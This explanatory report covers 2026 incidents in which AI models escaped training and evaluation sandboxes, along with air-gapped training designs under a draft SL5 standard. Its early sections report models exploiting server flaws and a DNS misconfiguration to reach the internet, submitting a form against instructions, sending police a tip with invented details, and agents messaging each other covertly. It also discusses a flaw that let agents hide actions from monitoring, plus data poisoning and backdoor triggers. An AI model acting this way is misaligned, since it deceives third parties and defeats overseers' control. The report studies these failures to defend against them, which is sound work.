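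Anthropic then extended its review beyond cybersecurity tests and published more cases on 9 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes them. Mythos Preview got an error from a scientific tool on a university website, found a flaw in one of its scripts and used the flaw to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although its instructions said to stop before that step. In another run, a model sent the police a tip with invented information, but a spam filter caught the tip. Models also got around paywalls and the limits of their web access tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

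In most of these October cases, the task came with web access, and the model used it in ways that its instructions or ordinary rules of conduct forbade. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the sandbox was meant to let the traffic through. Anthropic could either remove access to the live web or check every request, and it has done some of both.

Anthropic said the new cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the ones from July and September. The examples seem to support the company's own assessment. The review was still under way in October and also covers training and Anthropic's internal use of agents, so it may find worse cases.

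Outside testers had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI on 3 August that models had gone beyond the scope of a routine cybersecurity test on simulated networks. Two of the 19 such events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Taking a developer's own evaluations offline doesn't change how other organisations test its models.

### The error of 20 September

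OpenAI's next escape happened after two months of work on containment, during a task unrelated to hacking. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that an internal research model had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and the model then tried to contact search engines directly. When that failed, it found a configuration mistake in the server for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The server passed certain queries on to the outside, and the model used this to put questions to a public chatbot.

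Almost every network has a DNS server, and an engineer listing a cluster's outside connections may overlook it. A limit on outbound data wouldn't have stopped the model's queries, because they were short.

OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, compared with 54 days in the summer. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and a person cancelled it about two and a half hours later. Under rules OpenAI had published in August, staff have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the run. If this alert was highest-priority, the response was much too slow. Nothing suggests that the model tried to take any weights.

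OpenAI paused its frontier training again, this time for 11 days. It blocked the route in two independent places, restricted DNS queries to approved names and types, and decided not to resume training that model.

### What the models use instead of the live web

OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October and described the new setup on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its models now train in what it calls an offline world, a large collection of stored and indexed web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, programming environments and tools for operating a computer, but these no longer connect to live websites. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

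OpenAI's offline world of stored pages predates the October announcement. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says that the model in the September case found a way "outside of this offline world". The main change before 1 October was therefore that OpenAI closed off everything around the stored pages more thoroughly.

A collection of stored pages is offline only if it never fetches a missing page on request. If it did, it would have the same weakness as the package service in July. OpenAI seems aware of this danger. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September recommend attacking every service a model can access during training, and give the internet cache as an example.

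| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Work affected | Frontier training and most evaluation | Internal evaluations |
| Replacement for live websites | Stored and indexed web pages | Some public tests moved offline, others discontinued |
| Date | Training resumed on 1 October, announced on 23 October | Announced on 9 October |
| Condition for restoring access | Safeguards that "justify broader internet access" | Proof that safeguards and monitoring are reliable |

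Anthropic's measure is narrower. The Tribune describes restrictions only on evaluations, though Anthropic is also removing or repairing training tasks that reward a model for getting around the limits of its tools. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* goes further, saying Anthropic disabled live web access for its internal evaluations altogether. Anthropic has also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions, and says the updated tools blocked all the reported cases in testing. That test was fairly easy to pass because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

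Neither company set a date for restoring access, and OpenAI didn't say which improvements would be enough for it to do so. On 18 November, OpenAI still called training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

The restriction applies only during training. Afterwards, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work, and later customers do, and it gets more access to outside systems at each stage. OpenAI reasons that a model needs the tightest limits while nobody can yet be confident of its behaviour. This makes sense as long as the tests at the end of training can reveal a model that would misuse its access later. A model that behaves well with stored web pages may behave differently on a live website, where a form sent to the police actually reaches them.

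### OpenAI's agents against OpenAI's network

Before and after it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out. The agents were based on its models with the strongest hacking skills, and they worked on isolated copies of its infrastructure with the code and configuration details in hand. According to Diario TI, their goals were to reach an outside server, cross internal security boundaries and pass information between environments that should be separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

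OpenAI had already cut the number of outside connections after the July attack but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents discovered vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. Agents isolated in separate virtual computers also found ways to communicate with each other. OpenAI says it has patched software, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors about the flaws.

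These agents had the network's code and configuration, an advantage that a model in training wouldn't normally have. But the agents in July got through without them, so OpenAI was right not to rely on secrecy.

OpenAI says in its statement that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a limited claim, because routes existed and OpenAI relied partly on noticing any use of them. Monitoring contains a model only if someone or something stops the run in time, which did not happen on 20 September.

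According to Diario TI, citing Reuters, METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards in use, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Other parts of OpenAI's account are easier to check. Its agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library that much web software depends on, and the maintainers published corrected versions on 21 October. Public records like this show that the agents found real problems, but not how many are left.

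The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that OpenAI had fixed the flaws that current models can find. OpenAI expects future models to discover weaknesses that nobody knows about today, so it has made large-scale attack tests part of the safety case for frontier training (the documented argument that a run can go ahead securely) and has set aside computing power to continue them.

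### Why this isn't an air gap

Shirey's definition of an air gap rules out physical connections and automated transfers. The connections that OpenAI kept for metrics, logging and authentication involve both, so they don't meet the definition, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have an air gap. TechCentral reports that the company considers complete isolation infeasible for now because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

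A model has no internet access if nothing it does in its sandbox can reach a live server. A company can achieve this while still sending logs to a monitoring service in another city and letting engineers sign in from home. An air-gapped cluster allows neither, because it has no outside connections for staff, software or the model. OpenAI is trying to cut off the model's access, not to air-gap the cluster. The news report *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company's stated aim of preventing "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet" by a frontier model. That aim is compatible with an approved connection for one narrow purpose, which an air gap would exclude.

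In November, OpenAI used stronger wording, describing network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". This appears to contradict the reports from October. OpenAI may have removed the remaining connections since then, but it seems more likely that the cluster has no internet connection of its own and still exchanges data with internal services that do. According to Diario TI, the flaws let agents reach the internet through internal services that had kept limited outside connectivity. The package service was also an internal service of this kind.

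OpenAI's setup is therefore closest to a network that blocks all but a short list of destinations, with stored pages and several layers of isolation added. Anthropic's looks more like a set of sandboxes without live web access. The Tribune mentions no change to the clusters that run them.

A real air gap would have stopped both of OpenAI's escapes, because neither the package service nor the DNS server could have sent requests outside the network. It would not have kept the agents out of OpenAI's own research cluster, since that part of the attack happened inside the network. Even on a fully isolated network, a company has to keep agents apart from one another and from the systems that administer the cluster. People inside and outside the companies disagree about whether the additional protection of an air gap would be worth it.

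### Effects on the theft of weights

OpenAI's changes also give some protection against theft as a side effect. A thief who has taken over a machine in the training cluster still needs a route out, and OpenAI has closed many of those routes. Removing shared services and permanent privileges makes it harder for an intruder, human or model, to move between machines. In July, the agents held administrator rights on a research cluster and could reach secrets stored in the cloud, which is roughly the access a spy would want. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents took any weights.

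A thief could still use the remaining connections to send data out. A logging service, for example, normally sends data out all day, so stolen data could blend in. None of the reports on OpenAI's announcement specify how much data these connections can carry, so an outsider can't tell whether a theft through them would take hours or weeks.

Better monitoring of models may add to outgoing traffic. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing complete transcripts of what agents do where nobody can alter them. If that storage is outside the cluster, the transcripts need a route out, which a thief may also be able to use. Even if that route is a data diode, it needs a cap on how much data can leave.

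The offline world doesn't change who can read or copy the weights. OpenAI handles that separately, and its August report lists tighter access to model weights alongside isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access. Some access controls are older than the incidents. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, which covers the company's practices in 2024, mentions private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic, and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights.

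Anthropic's restriction probably has even less effect on theft. An evaluation that uses stored pages still runs the model on the same accelerators, with the same copy of the weights in the same place. Anthropic's bandwidth limits and approval rules protect that copy whether or not the model can open a live website.

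## How would an air-gapped training network be laid out, and what could cross its boundary?

The draft SL5 standard describes a large isolated network containing smaller, stricter zones called weight enclaves. Staff and most research systems use the outer network, and only machines that handle the model weights are in the enclaves. Data, software and finished models can cross these boundaries, each by its own procedure. The design's two main weaknesses are that nobody can reliably detect poisoned training data and that a company may be unable to train one model across several sites.

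Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. About 100 security engineers and other specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators take part in its technical work. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but the people named don't necessarily agree with everything in the draft.

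Version 0.1 dates from March 2026, and the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated it on 4 June without changing the version number. It covers only measures that a company has to start years in advance, such as special buildings and hardware. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* explains that this is urgent because, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

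The draft is written as additions to NIST's main catalogue of security controls. A complete standard would need many more controls, so a company couldn't build an SL5 network from version 0.1 alone. NIST (2026) scheduled Thiergart to present the draft at a workshop on AI data centres, which shows official interest but not endorsement.

### The outer network and the weight enclaves

The outer network has no connection to any external network, and nothing on it is accessible to the public. Because the air gap surrounds the whole network rather than each building, the network can span several data centres and offices. For example, an employee in a guarded room in San Francisco could use a computer on the outer network to work with a cluster in another state.

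The weight enclaves inside the outer network hold what Thiergart and colleagues call covered models, along with every system that needs direct access to those models' weights.

| Zone | What is in it | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Covered models; training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work | A controlled interface to the outer network, with a hardware cap on outgoing data; no direct link to other enclaves |
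| Outer network | Staff computers, research code, less dangerous models, experiments run by AI | Encrypted links between the company's own sites; none to the outside |
| Staging area | Incoming data that hasn't passed screening | Physically separate from internal systems |

The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but they don't meet Shirey's definition on their own, because programs and requests go in and answers come out over an automated connection to the outer network. The enclaves are air-gapped from the internet only because the outer network is.

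The cap applies only to outgoing data, so a company can still send a large training set into an enclave quickly. Work that involves a lot of data but no covered weights is better done on the outer network, where the cap doesn't slow it down.

When a covered model runs an experiment, the model stays inside the enclave and sends out the code as text. The code runs on the outer network, in a confined machine with few privileges. It may not have had human review, so it makes sense to keep it away from the weights. But it shares a network with the staff's computers, and only the confinement separates the two.

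Under the draft, the company decides which models count as covered, so a model's protection depends on how well the company judges its capabilities. If the company sets the threshold too high, a valuable model will stay on the outer network, where the rules are looser.

### Links between buildings

Each weight enclave has to fit into a single facility. The chips in a training cluster exchange huge amounts of data, so an enclave spread over two buildings would need a very fast line between them. A thief who gained control of that line could steal the weights through it, bypassing the cap on outgoing data.

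The outer network carries less sensitive traffic, and the draft allows it to link distant sites. At the edge of each building, all traffic passes through encryptors, devices that scramble outgoing data and unscramble incoming data. The draft requires at least two in a row, from different manufacturers, so the data is encrypted twice. This follows an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two".

If one manufacturer's device has a flaw in its hardware, software or handling of keys, the other device still protects the data. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, and the flaws are independent, the chance of knowing one in both is 1 in 10,000. In practice it may be higher, because rival manufacturers sometimes use the same chips or software library.

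Using two encryptors also means that two devices can fail. A broken encryptor should block all traffic rather than let it through unencrypted, but then a single fault cuts off a site. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to build in spares without weakening the protection, or whether the encryptors' certification level is high enough. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors have access to them.

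The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance link, even one with several encryptors, can withstand attacks by the most capable states. If none can, the San Francisco office is a problem too, and its staff might have to move to the data centre.

One rule requires all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area of a building, even encrypted traffic, to run through hardened or alarmed conduits. That is feasible between neighbouring buildings but not across a country. If the rule covers the answers a model sends to a distant office, the office can't use the model. Presumably the rule is meant to stop applying once data reaches the outer network, and a later version should make this clear.

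### Bringing in training data

Data from outside first goes to the staging area, where software screens it for material that could compromise a model, such as training examples that teach it a hidden behaviour or text written to override its instructions. The software screens everything a model might read, including images, audio, code and configuration files, however the company plans to use it. Data that passes can enter the air-gapped network. Anything the software flags or can't classify stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it.

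Thiergart and colleagues' detailed rules require human review only for data in quarantine, although their summary gives the impression that people check all incoming data. A company may check just a sample of the quarantined data, provided the sample is large enough to show how well the software works.

People could not review everything. Suppose the company wants to bring in 20 trillion tokens of text. At 4 bytes each, that is 80 terabytes, which is easy to carry across an air gap on a handful of large hard drives. But at 3,000 characters a page, it is almost 27 billion pages. One person reviewing a page a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 250,000 years. If the software flagged only one page in a thousand, the review would still take 250 person-years.

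Human reviewers therefore can't compensate for weak screening software. They mostly see what it has flagged, so they are unlikely to notice what it missed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available software isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. An attacker can test planted text on any publicly available detector and rewrite it until it passes, and a hidden behaviour might depend on many pages that each look harmless.

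An air gap does little against this attack because the company itself carries in the poisoned data, though it may make some hidden behaviours harder to exploit. If a model reacts to a secret phrase, the attacker must also get that phrase through the screening to the model. But a trigger can also be something that comes up in ordinary work, such as a date or a type of task. A model used in the company's research could then sabotage experiments or write insecure code without further contact with the attacker.

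The draft requires staging and further research on detection, but states that the research may not succeed. It also requires the company to record which version of the detector screened which data, so that the company can rescreen the data when a much better version appears. Rescreening helps most if the company hasn't trained on the data yet. If it has, it may have to retrain the affected models, which it can identify only if it also recorded the data used in each training run.

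### Software and patches

Code from outside goes through the staging area as well, because models may read it as well as run it. Researchers can then try it out on the outer network without a full human review. A program that is to run in a weight enclave has a longer route:

1. A researcher writes the program and tries it out on the outer network, perhaps with a less capable model.
2. Testers examine it on the assumption that a state may have tampered with it.
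3. The company adds a cryptographic signature to the approved version.
4. The program enters the enclave, and the accelerators check the signature before they run it.

The signature check applies even to the small programs for individual mathematical operations. Security patches for the enclave take the same route. The accelerators' built-in software must also carry the manufacturer's signature. A company can test the manufacturer's updates, but it still depends on the manufacturer to keep its signing key safe.

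The draft bans interactive programming inside the enclaves, which will probably affect interpretability researchers most. They often look at a model's internal values, notice something odd and change their program a minute later. In an enclave, every change has to be tested and signed first.

Researchers also can't send the model's internal values to the outer network and study them there. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 values in each layer for every token, at 2 bytes per value. That is 2 megabytes per token, which takes 16 seconds to send at a megabit a second. Sending the values for a million tokens would take about half a year. The researchers therefore need signed programs that do most of the analysis inside and send out only a summary. A company could make this easier by approving a flexible set of tools in advance, but more flexible tools would also let a thief do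 more.

Even if each signed program is harmless on its own, an attacker who controls the host computer could run approved operations in an order that copies out parts of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chips accept only approved sequences, or that companies merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that none can leak data. They don't yet know whether either approach is practical for training or interpretability.

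### Research results

A result may have to cross two boundaries, first from the enclave to the outer network and then to the outside world. At the enclave boundary, the cap limits the amount of data, and the company monitors the traffic for hidden messages. A model's answers are small enough to fit under the cap, especially if the enclave processes them first.

A compromised server could also hide data outside the text of its messages, in the delays between them or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway that would remove such channels from the wires between a cluster and the outside. The gateway is meant for auditing what a cluster is doing, but a similar device at the edge of an enclave would also make theft harder.

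Version 0.1 offers much less guidance on results that leave the outer network. It counts research, software and model outputs among the assets to protect, but its screening rules deal with incoming data. A company would need its own procedure for releasing research papers, reports to investors or software. Someone would have to read the material and decide whether it gives away a protected method before carrying it out of the network. A data cap could not replace this review, because a valuable idea may take up less than a page.

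### Finished weights

A finished model usually has to reach other machines, perhaps in another enclave. The file is far too large for the capped connection, so the company must move it on an encrypted disk. At least two authorised people must approve an operation on the weights, and one of them must hold the company's highest internal clearance. The company can enforce this by splitting the encryption key so neither person can decrypt the disk alone.

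Someone who steals the encrypted disk in transit gets nothing useful unless they can break the encryption or also get the key, so the key should travel separately. Once the disk arrives, it is another copy of the weights to protect, and the company should erase it or keep it under the same controls.

A company that offers a model to the public has to copy it out of the SL5 network, and protecting the original then matters much less. The company can avoid this by keeping its best model for internal use and selling a weaker one.

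### Training at several sites

Suppose a company wants to train a model the size of Mistral Large 4 but has two data centres, each with only half the chips it needs. In the usual method, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites average their gradients, which are the corrections to the weights, so the copies stay the same.

The gradients are about as large as the model, or 2.1 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. If a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send about 1.7 terabits a second. A cap of one megabit a second is more than a million times too low. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* also describes links of a few kilobits a second as useless for this kind of training.

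Thiergart and colleagues suggest an exchange once a day by courier, which they call speculative. A disk carrying 2.1 terabytes a day moves as much data as a constant connection of 194 megabits a second, so it has enough capacity. The problem is the day-long wait between exchanges. At 10 seconds a step, each site takes 8,640 steps in that time, and the two copies of the model learn different things from different data. Averaging them may then give a poor model.

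Low-communication training methods are designed to reduce this problem. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains alone for many steps. The groups then combine the total changes in their weights and continue from a common model. The main experiments had 500 steps between exchanges, and the largest models had 400 million parameters. The courier schedule has 17 times as many steps between exchanges, for a model more than 2,000 times as large. Later versions such as Streaming DiLoCo mainly reduce how much data has to move at once, which helps little when a courier carries the data on a disk.

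If the sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, the courier would have to arrive every 83 minutes. That might be possible between neighbouring sites, but it means 17 deliveries a day in each direction, any of which could be stolen or mixed up. The company could also process more data in each step and so need fewer steps a day, but beyond a certain point larger steps use computing power less efficiently.

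Thiergart and colleagues use reinforcement learning as their example of the daily exchange, which looks more realistic there. A step can take much longer in reinforcement learning because the model has to finish a set of tasks before it gets a score. If a step takes 10 minutes, a day has only 144 steps, well below the 500 between exchanges in DiLoCo. Other factors matter too, so this doesn't prove that daily exchanges would work, but it makes an experiment worthwhile.

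Alternatively, one site could do all the training, and a courier could bring the current weights to the others once a day. Those sites would run the model on practice tasks and send back its attempts as text. A connection of one megabit a second can carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day without compression. The attempts would come from a model up to a day out of date, which makes them less useful for training, but no gradients would have to move between buildings.

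If none of this works well enough, the company has to put all the chips for one training run into a single facility. It could still use its other sites for different models, each in its own enclave.

### Serving users without exposing the weights

RAND's August 2026 design for inference data centres shows how outsiders might use a model that stays in a highly protected facility. The facility only runs trained models, so it has no researchers who constantly need new software and no training data to bring in. Its designers can therefore leave out most of the functions that make a training network hard to protect.

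RAND's design divides the facility into strictly separated zones with data diodes between them, so an attacker who takes over the computers that receive requests doesn't automatically get access to the weights. The design is also meant to protect users' data and the company's algorithms.

A service needs a path in for requests and a path out for answers. *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), a patent application unrelated to RAND's report, describes one design with two diodes, one carrying data from the less secure side to the more secure side and the other carrying data back. With an ordinary cable, a single connection handles both directions, and a flaw in its software may let an attacker take control of the session. With two diodes, the company can check each direction separately, though the outgoing diode still needs a cap and a check on what passes through.

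RAND proposes formally verified protocols for messages between zones. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. A company might prove, for example, that no message from the zone with the weights can exceed a certain length. The proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Verification also becomes very difficult for large programs, so RAND has good reason to include only the features the facility needs.

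RAND says the technology is proven and that companies could build such facilities today. But it recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so the complete system is still a proposal. RAND says little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would limit the facilities, so it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

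Comer and Young (2026) made very similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Comer works at RAND, though the presentation doesn't link it to RAND's report. Their data centre has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment and very few people on site. It is available only some of the time, and its users must tolerate delays. Comer and Young compare it to a factory and see limited benefit in adding more controls to a general-purpose data centre.

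If "no networking" also applies to the users, their requests have to arrive on disks, and the facility can have a genuine air gap. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up 4 gigabytes, so a courier could bring them back on a memory stick. This would suit analysts who can leave a large set of questions overnight. It would be useless for a chatbot and probably too slow for most emergencies, where RAND's diodes make more sense.

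If the software can't be changed, an attacker can't slip in a malicious update, but a flaw discovered later stays in place until the operator replaces the system. Users would also have to supply any recent documents the model needs, since it couldn't look them up.

In 2024, RAND suggested a sealed device that would hold the weights and release only answers, which would apply the same idea to a single piece of hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible security projects by importance. It ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module of this kind eighth.

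### A model that works against the company

Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for misaligned models, though later versions probably will. The layout already helps somewhat, because a model in an enclave can't send its own weights out quickly and nothing on the outer network can reach the internet.

The model still has influence inside the network, because it writes experiments that run on the outer network and may write or review programs that later enter the enclaves. A signature on such a program gives little assurance if the reviewers relied on the same model to find its flaws. At least one reviewer should therefore work without that model's help, though people may struggle to keep up if the model writes most of the code.

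Agents in the confined machines could also leave one another messages through a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did. A company that adopted the draft would have to add its own rules for separating agents and for stopping a run when monitoring raises an alarm. Whoever responds to the alarm would also need to be on the isolated network or have another quick way to cut the power.

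## What buildings, chips and staff would air-gapped training need?

Air-gapped training would need buildings built like intelligence facilities, accelerators that block access from their host computers, and staff vetted almost as thoroughly as people with government clearances. A company can construct the buildings if it starts early enough. The chips are harder to obtain, because current products don't meet all the requirements of the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

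An air gap closes the network route to the weights, but they are still in a building, on chips that other companies made and within reach of technicians. A spy with a radio receiver outside the wall, a hidden circuit in a chip or a technician with a disk could still get at them. NIST's guidance on hardware security describes the physical platform as the first layer of any layered defence, because software controls are trustworthy only if the hardware they run on is.

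### Rules written for secure rooms

The draft takes its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010. The directive covers SCIFs, the rooms and buildings where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Under the draft, every machine with a network path to protected information, including staff computers in a distant office, has to be in a "red zone" built to these rules. Areas with no such path are "black zones" and can be in the same building.

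An intruder should have to get past several barriers to reach a red zone, such as a fence, a guarded building entrance and a controlled area around the zone. Each barrier gives the guards another chance to notice the intruder. The zone's entrances are vestibules with two interlocking doors. People have to identify themselves there in more than one way, and sensors detect anyone who tries to slip in behind a colleague.

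The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, soundproofed to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are banned unless safety codes require them, in which case they can't open and must block light and radio signals. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are also banned. Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside. After an alarm, guards must respond within 15 minutes if sensitive material is locked in approved containers, or within five minutes if it isn't. A running training cluster can't be locked in a container, so the five-minute limit presumably applies.

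The draft's rule on hardened or alarmed conduits for enclave traffic is stricter than the SCIF rules, which require them only for unencrypted traffic.

TEMPEST measures protect against signals that equipment gives off unintentionally. A working chip emits weak radio waves, and the power it draws varies with its calculations. An attacker who records either signal may be able to work out some of what the chip is processing. Such leaks are probably slow, which makes encryption keys a much better target than weights. At one bit a second, a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes, while leaking the half-terabyte version of Mistral Large 4 would take roughly 130,000 years.

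The draft requires radio shielding around each red zone and dedicated equipment that hides the pattern of power use from anyone monitoring the supply line. Machines that process covered models also need shielded racks, which should weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

The shielded racks also help with containment. Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to communicate with someone outside. A cap on network traffic wouldn't prevent this.

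### From a room to a data centre

ICD 705 works well for a suite of offices, but a data centre for frontier training can draw hundreds of megawatts. If its chips use 300 megawatts at 130 kilowatts per rack, it has about 2,300 racks, and almost all of that electricity turns into heat. The cooling air or water has to pass through each rack's shielding and then through the building's shell, and every opening can let signals out. Radio waves at 10 gigahertz are 3 centimetres long, so they can escape through a gap of about 2 centimetres. Narrow metal tubes can carry the air or water while blocking the waves, but every rack would need them, and technicians would have to close the shielding properly after each repair.

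Power is a problem for a similar reason. The equipment that hides an office's power use has to handle only the load of some lights and computers, but in a training cluster it must handle the full supply, which can swing sharply when thousands of chips start and pause together.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that serve more than one red zone, and whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They also leave open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They suggest that SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705 with additional rules for AI data centres. A company that builds before those rules exist may pay for shielding it doesn't need, or leave out something that is very hard to add once the chips are running.

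Another open question is who should approve the finished building. A government SCIF needs government accreditation, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because the person who would have to reject the building works for the company that paid for it and wants to use it. An outside inspector would cost very little compared with the construction.

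### How a chip keeps its host out

An accelerator normally works for a host computer, which loads its programs and can read its memory. An attacker who takes over the host can therefore copy the weights from the accelerator, even if the company encrypts every disk. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In the version the draft requires, the accelerator itself decides what the host can see:

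1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, inside a small protected circuit that the host can't read. This circuit is the root of trust, the part that all later checks depend on.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its built-in software and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record and sends it to the system that holds the weights. This step, called attestation, shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved software.
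4. If the record is correct, the system sends the weights in encrypted form. The chip blocks the host from part of its memory and only then decrypts them there.
5. Chips that work on the same model check one another's identity and encrypt everything they exchange, without relying on the host.
6. Before the chip lets the host read any results, it encrypts them.

The order of steps 4 and 6 matters because an attacker would have a brief chance to read the weights if the chip decrypted them before blocking the host.

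The weights are still unencrypted inside the chip while it calculates, so someone with physical access could try to read them from the computing circuits or the memory. The draft therefore requires tamper protection for the root of trust and every part that handles unencrypted data. For example, a chip might erase its secrets when it detects that someone has opened it.

Attestation shows that the approved software is running, but that software may still have a flaw. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced confidential computing systems depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them can expose the weights. Most current work also focuses on inference, while a training cluster must protect training data, new methods and saved checkpoints too. The protection can also hinder the company's own security team, which may have to investigate an incident without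 seeing inside the protected memory.

### What current chips lack

Thiergart and colleagues name two security gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. First, the chips' memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's processor, so an attacker who breaks into that area may also reach the accelerator. Second, commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Current products also can't stop a compromised host from combining approved operations in a way that leaks the weights.

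Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025) reports that Daniel Genkin, a professor there, found major vulnerabilities in secure enclaves, a type of protected hardware area that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all sell. As long as chips have this weakness, a company has to rely on guards and locked doors to keep attackers away from them. More secure chips would also limit what a bribed technician could do once inside.

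Nvidia has since announced a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection between them and is the first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. That meets much of the draft's requirement for encrypted links. But Nvidia includes the ordinary processors in the protected area, which suggests that the GPUs' security still depends on them. Encrypted links also don't protect data inside a chip from someone who opens the chip.

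Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the host's processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its built-in software checks that tasks run in an approved order, which makes it harder to combine harmless operations into a leak. Thiergart and colleagues consider the approach promising. The design suggests that chips can work this way, but companies can't buy it, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

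The other defence against such leaks is to merge small operations into larger tested programs. This needs no cooperation from the chip manufacturer, but it complicates the company's own software and can't make up for the lack of tamper protection.

### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical solution called the secure weight module, a sealed device of the kind RAND suggested in 2024. All calculations with the weights take place inside it. It has no operating system or drivers and can't run arbitrary programs, so an attacker has far fewer components to exploit. A simpler device should also be easier to verify mathematically than an ordinary GPU with its billions of transistors.

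Inside the module, the weights would be stored in write-once memory. Questions and intermediate results would go in a separate memory, with fixed connections that can't carry weights into it. An independent circuit would check for invalid operations and raise a fault if it found one.

The sealed devices that banks and other companies use to protect secret keys contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need something close to a full GPU in the same kind of enclosure, and would have to withstand physical attacks by a state. Leading firms estimate that this level of tamper resistance will take 18 months to four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years away from production. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it should lose less than about 10% of its performance to be practical.

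The bigger limitation for an air-gapped training network is that the module can't train a model, because training changes the weights at every step and the module's weight store can only be written once. The module could protect finished models for customers and internal research, but the training cluster would still depend on confidential computing and the building around it.

Even a perfectly sealed module has to release answers, and a rival could train an imitation on them. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module could return less detailed outputs, add a little random noise and monitor for suspicious patterns of questions. They note that decades of mathematical work made it safe to use sealed devices for secret keys, and that nothing equivalent exists yet for AI models.

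### Chips and parts from other companies

Confidential computing protects a company only if the chip matches the manufacturer's design and nobody sabotaged that design. An attacker who changes a chip in the factory can add a backdoor that bypasses all of its other protections. An air gap may stop the attacker from activating the backdoor over the internet, but something in the data or a spy inside could still trigger it.

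The draft mostly follows NIST's existing guidance on supply chains. The company keeps a list of its direct suppliers that records what each one provides, which systems use it and how critical it is. It continuously assesses all suppliers and buys critical parts from manufacturers on an approved list. Contracts pass the security requirements on to subcontractors, and the company is also supposed to look at its suppliers' suppliers and beyond. Where possible, it should have more than one source for critical parts. That is realistic for cables and network equipment, but very few companies make accelerators suited to frontier training. Where a second source isn't realistic, the draft allows other precautions.

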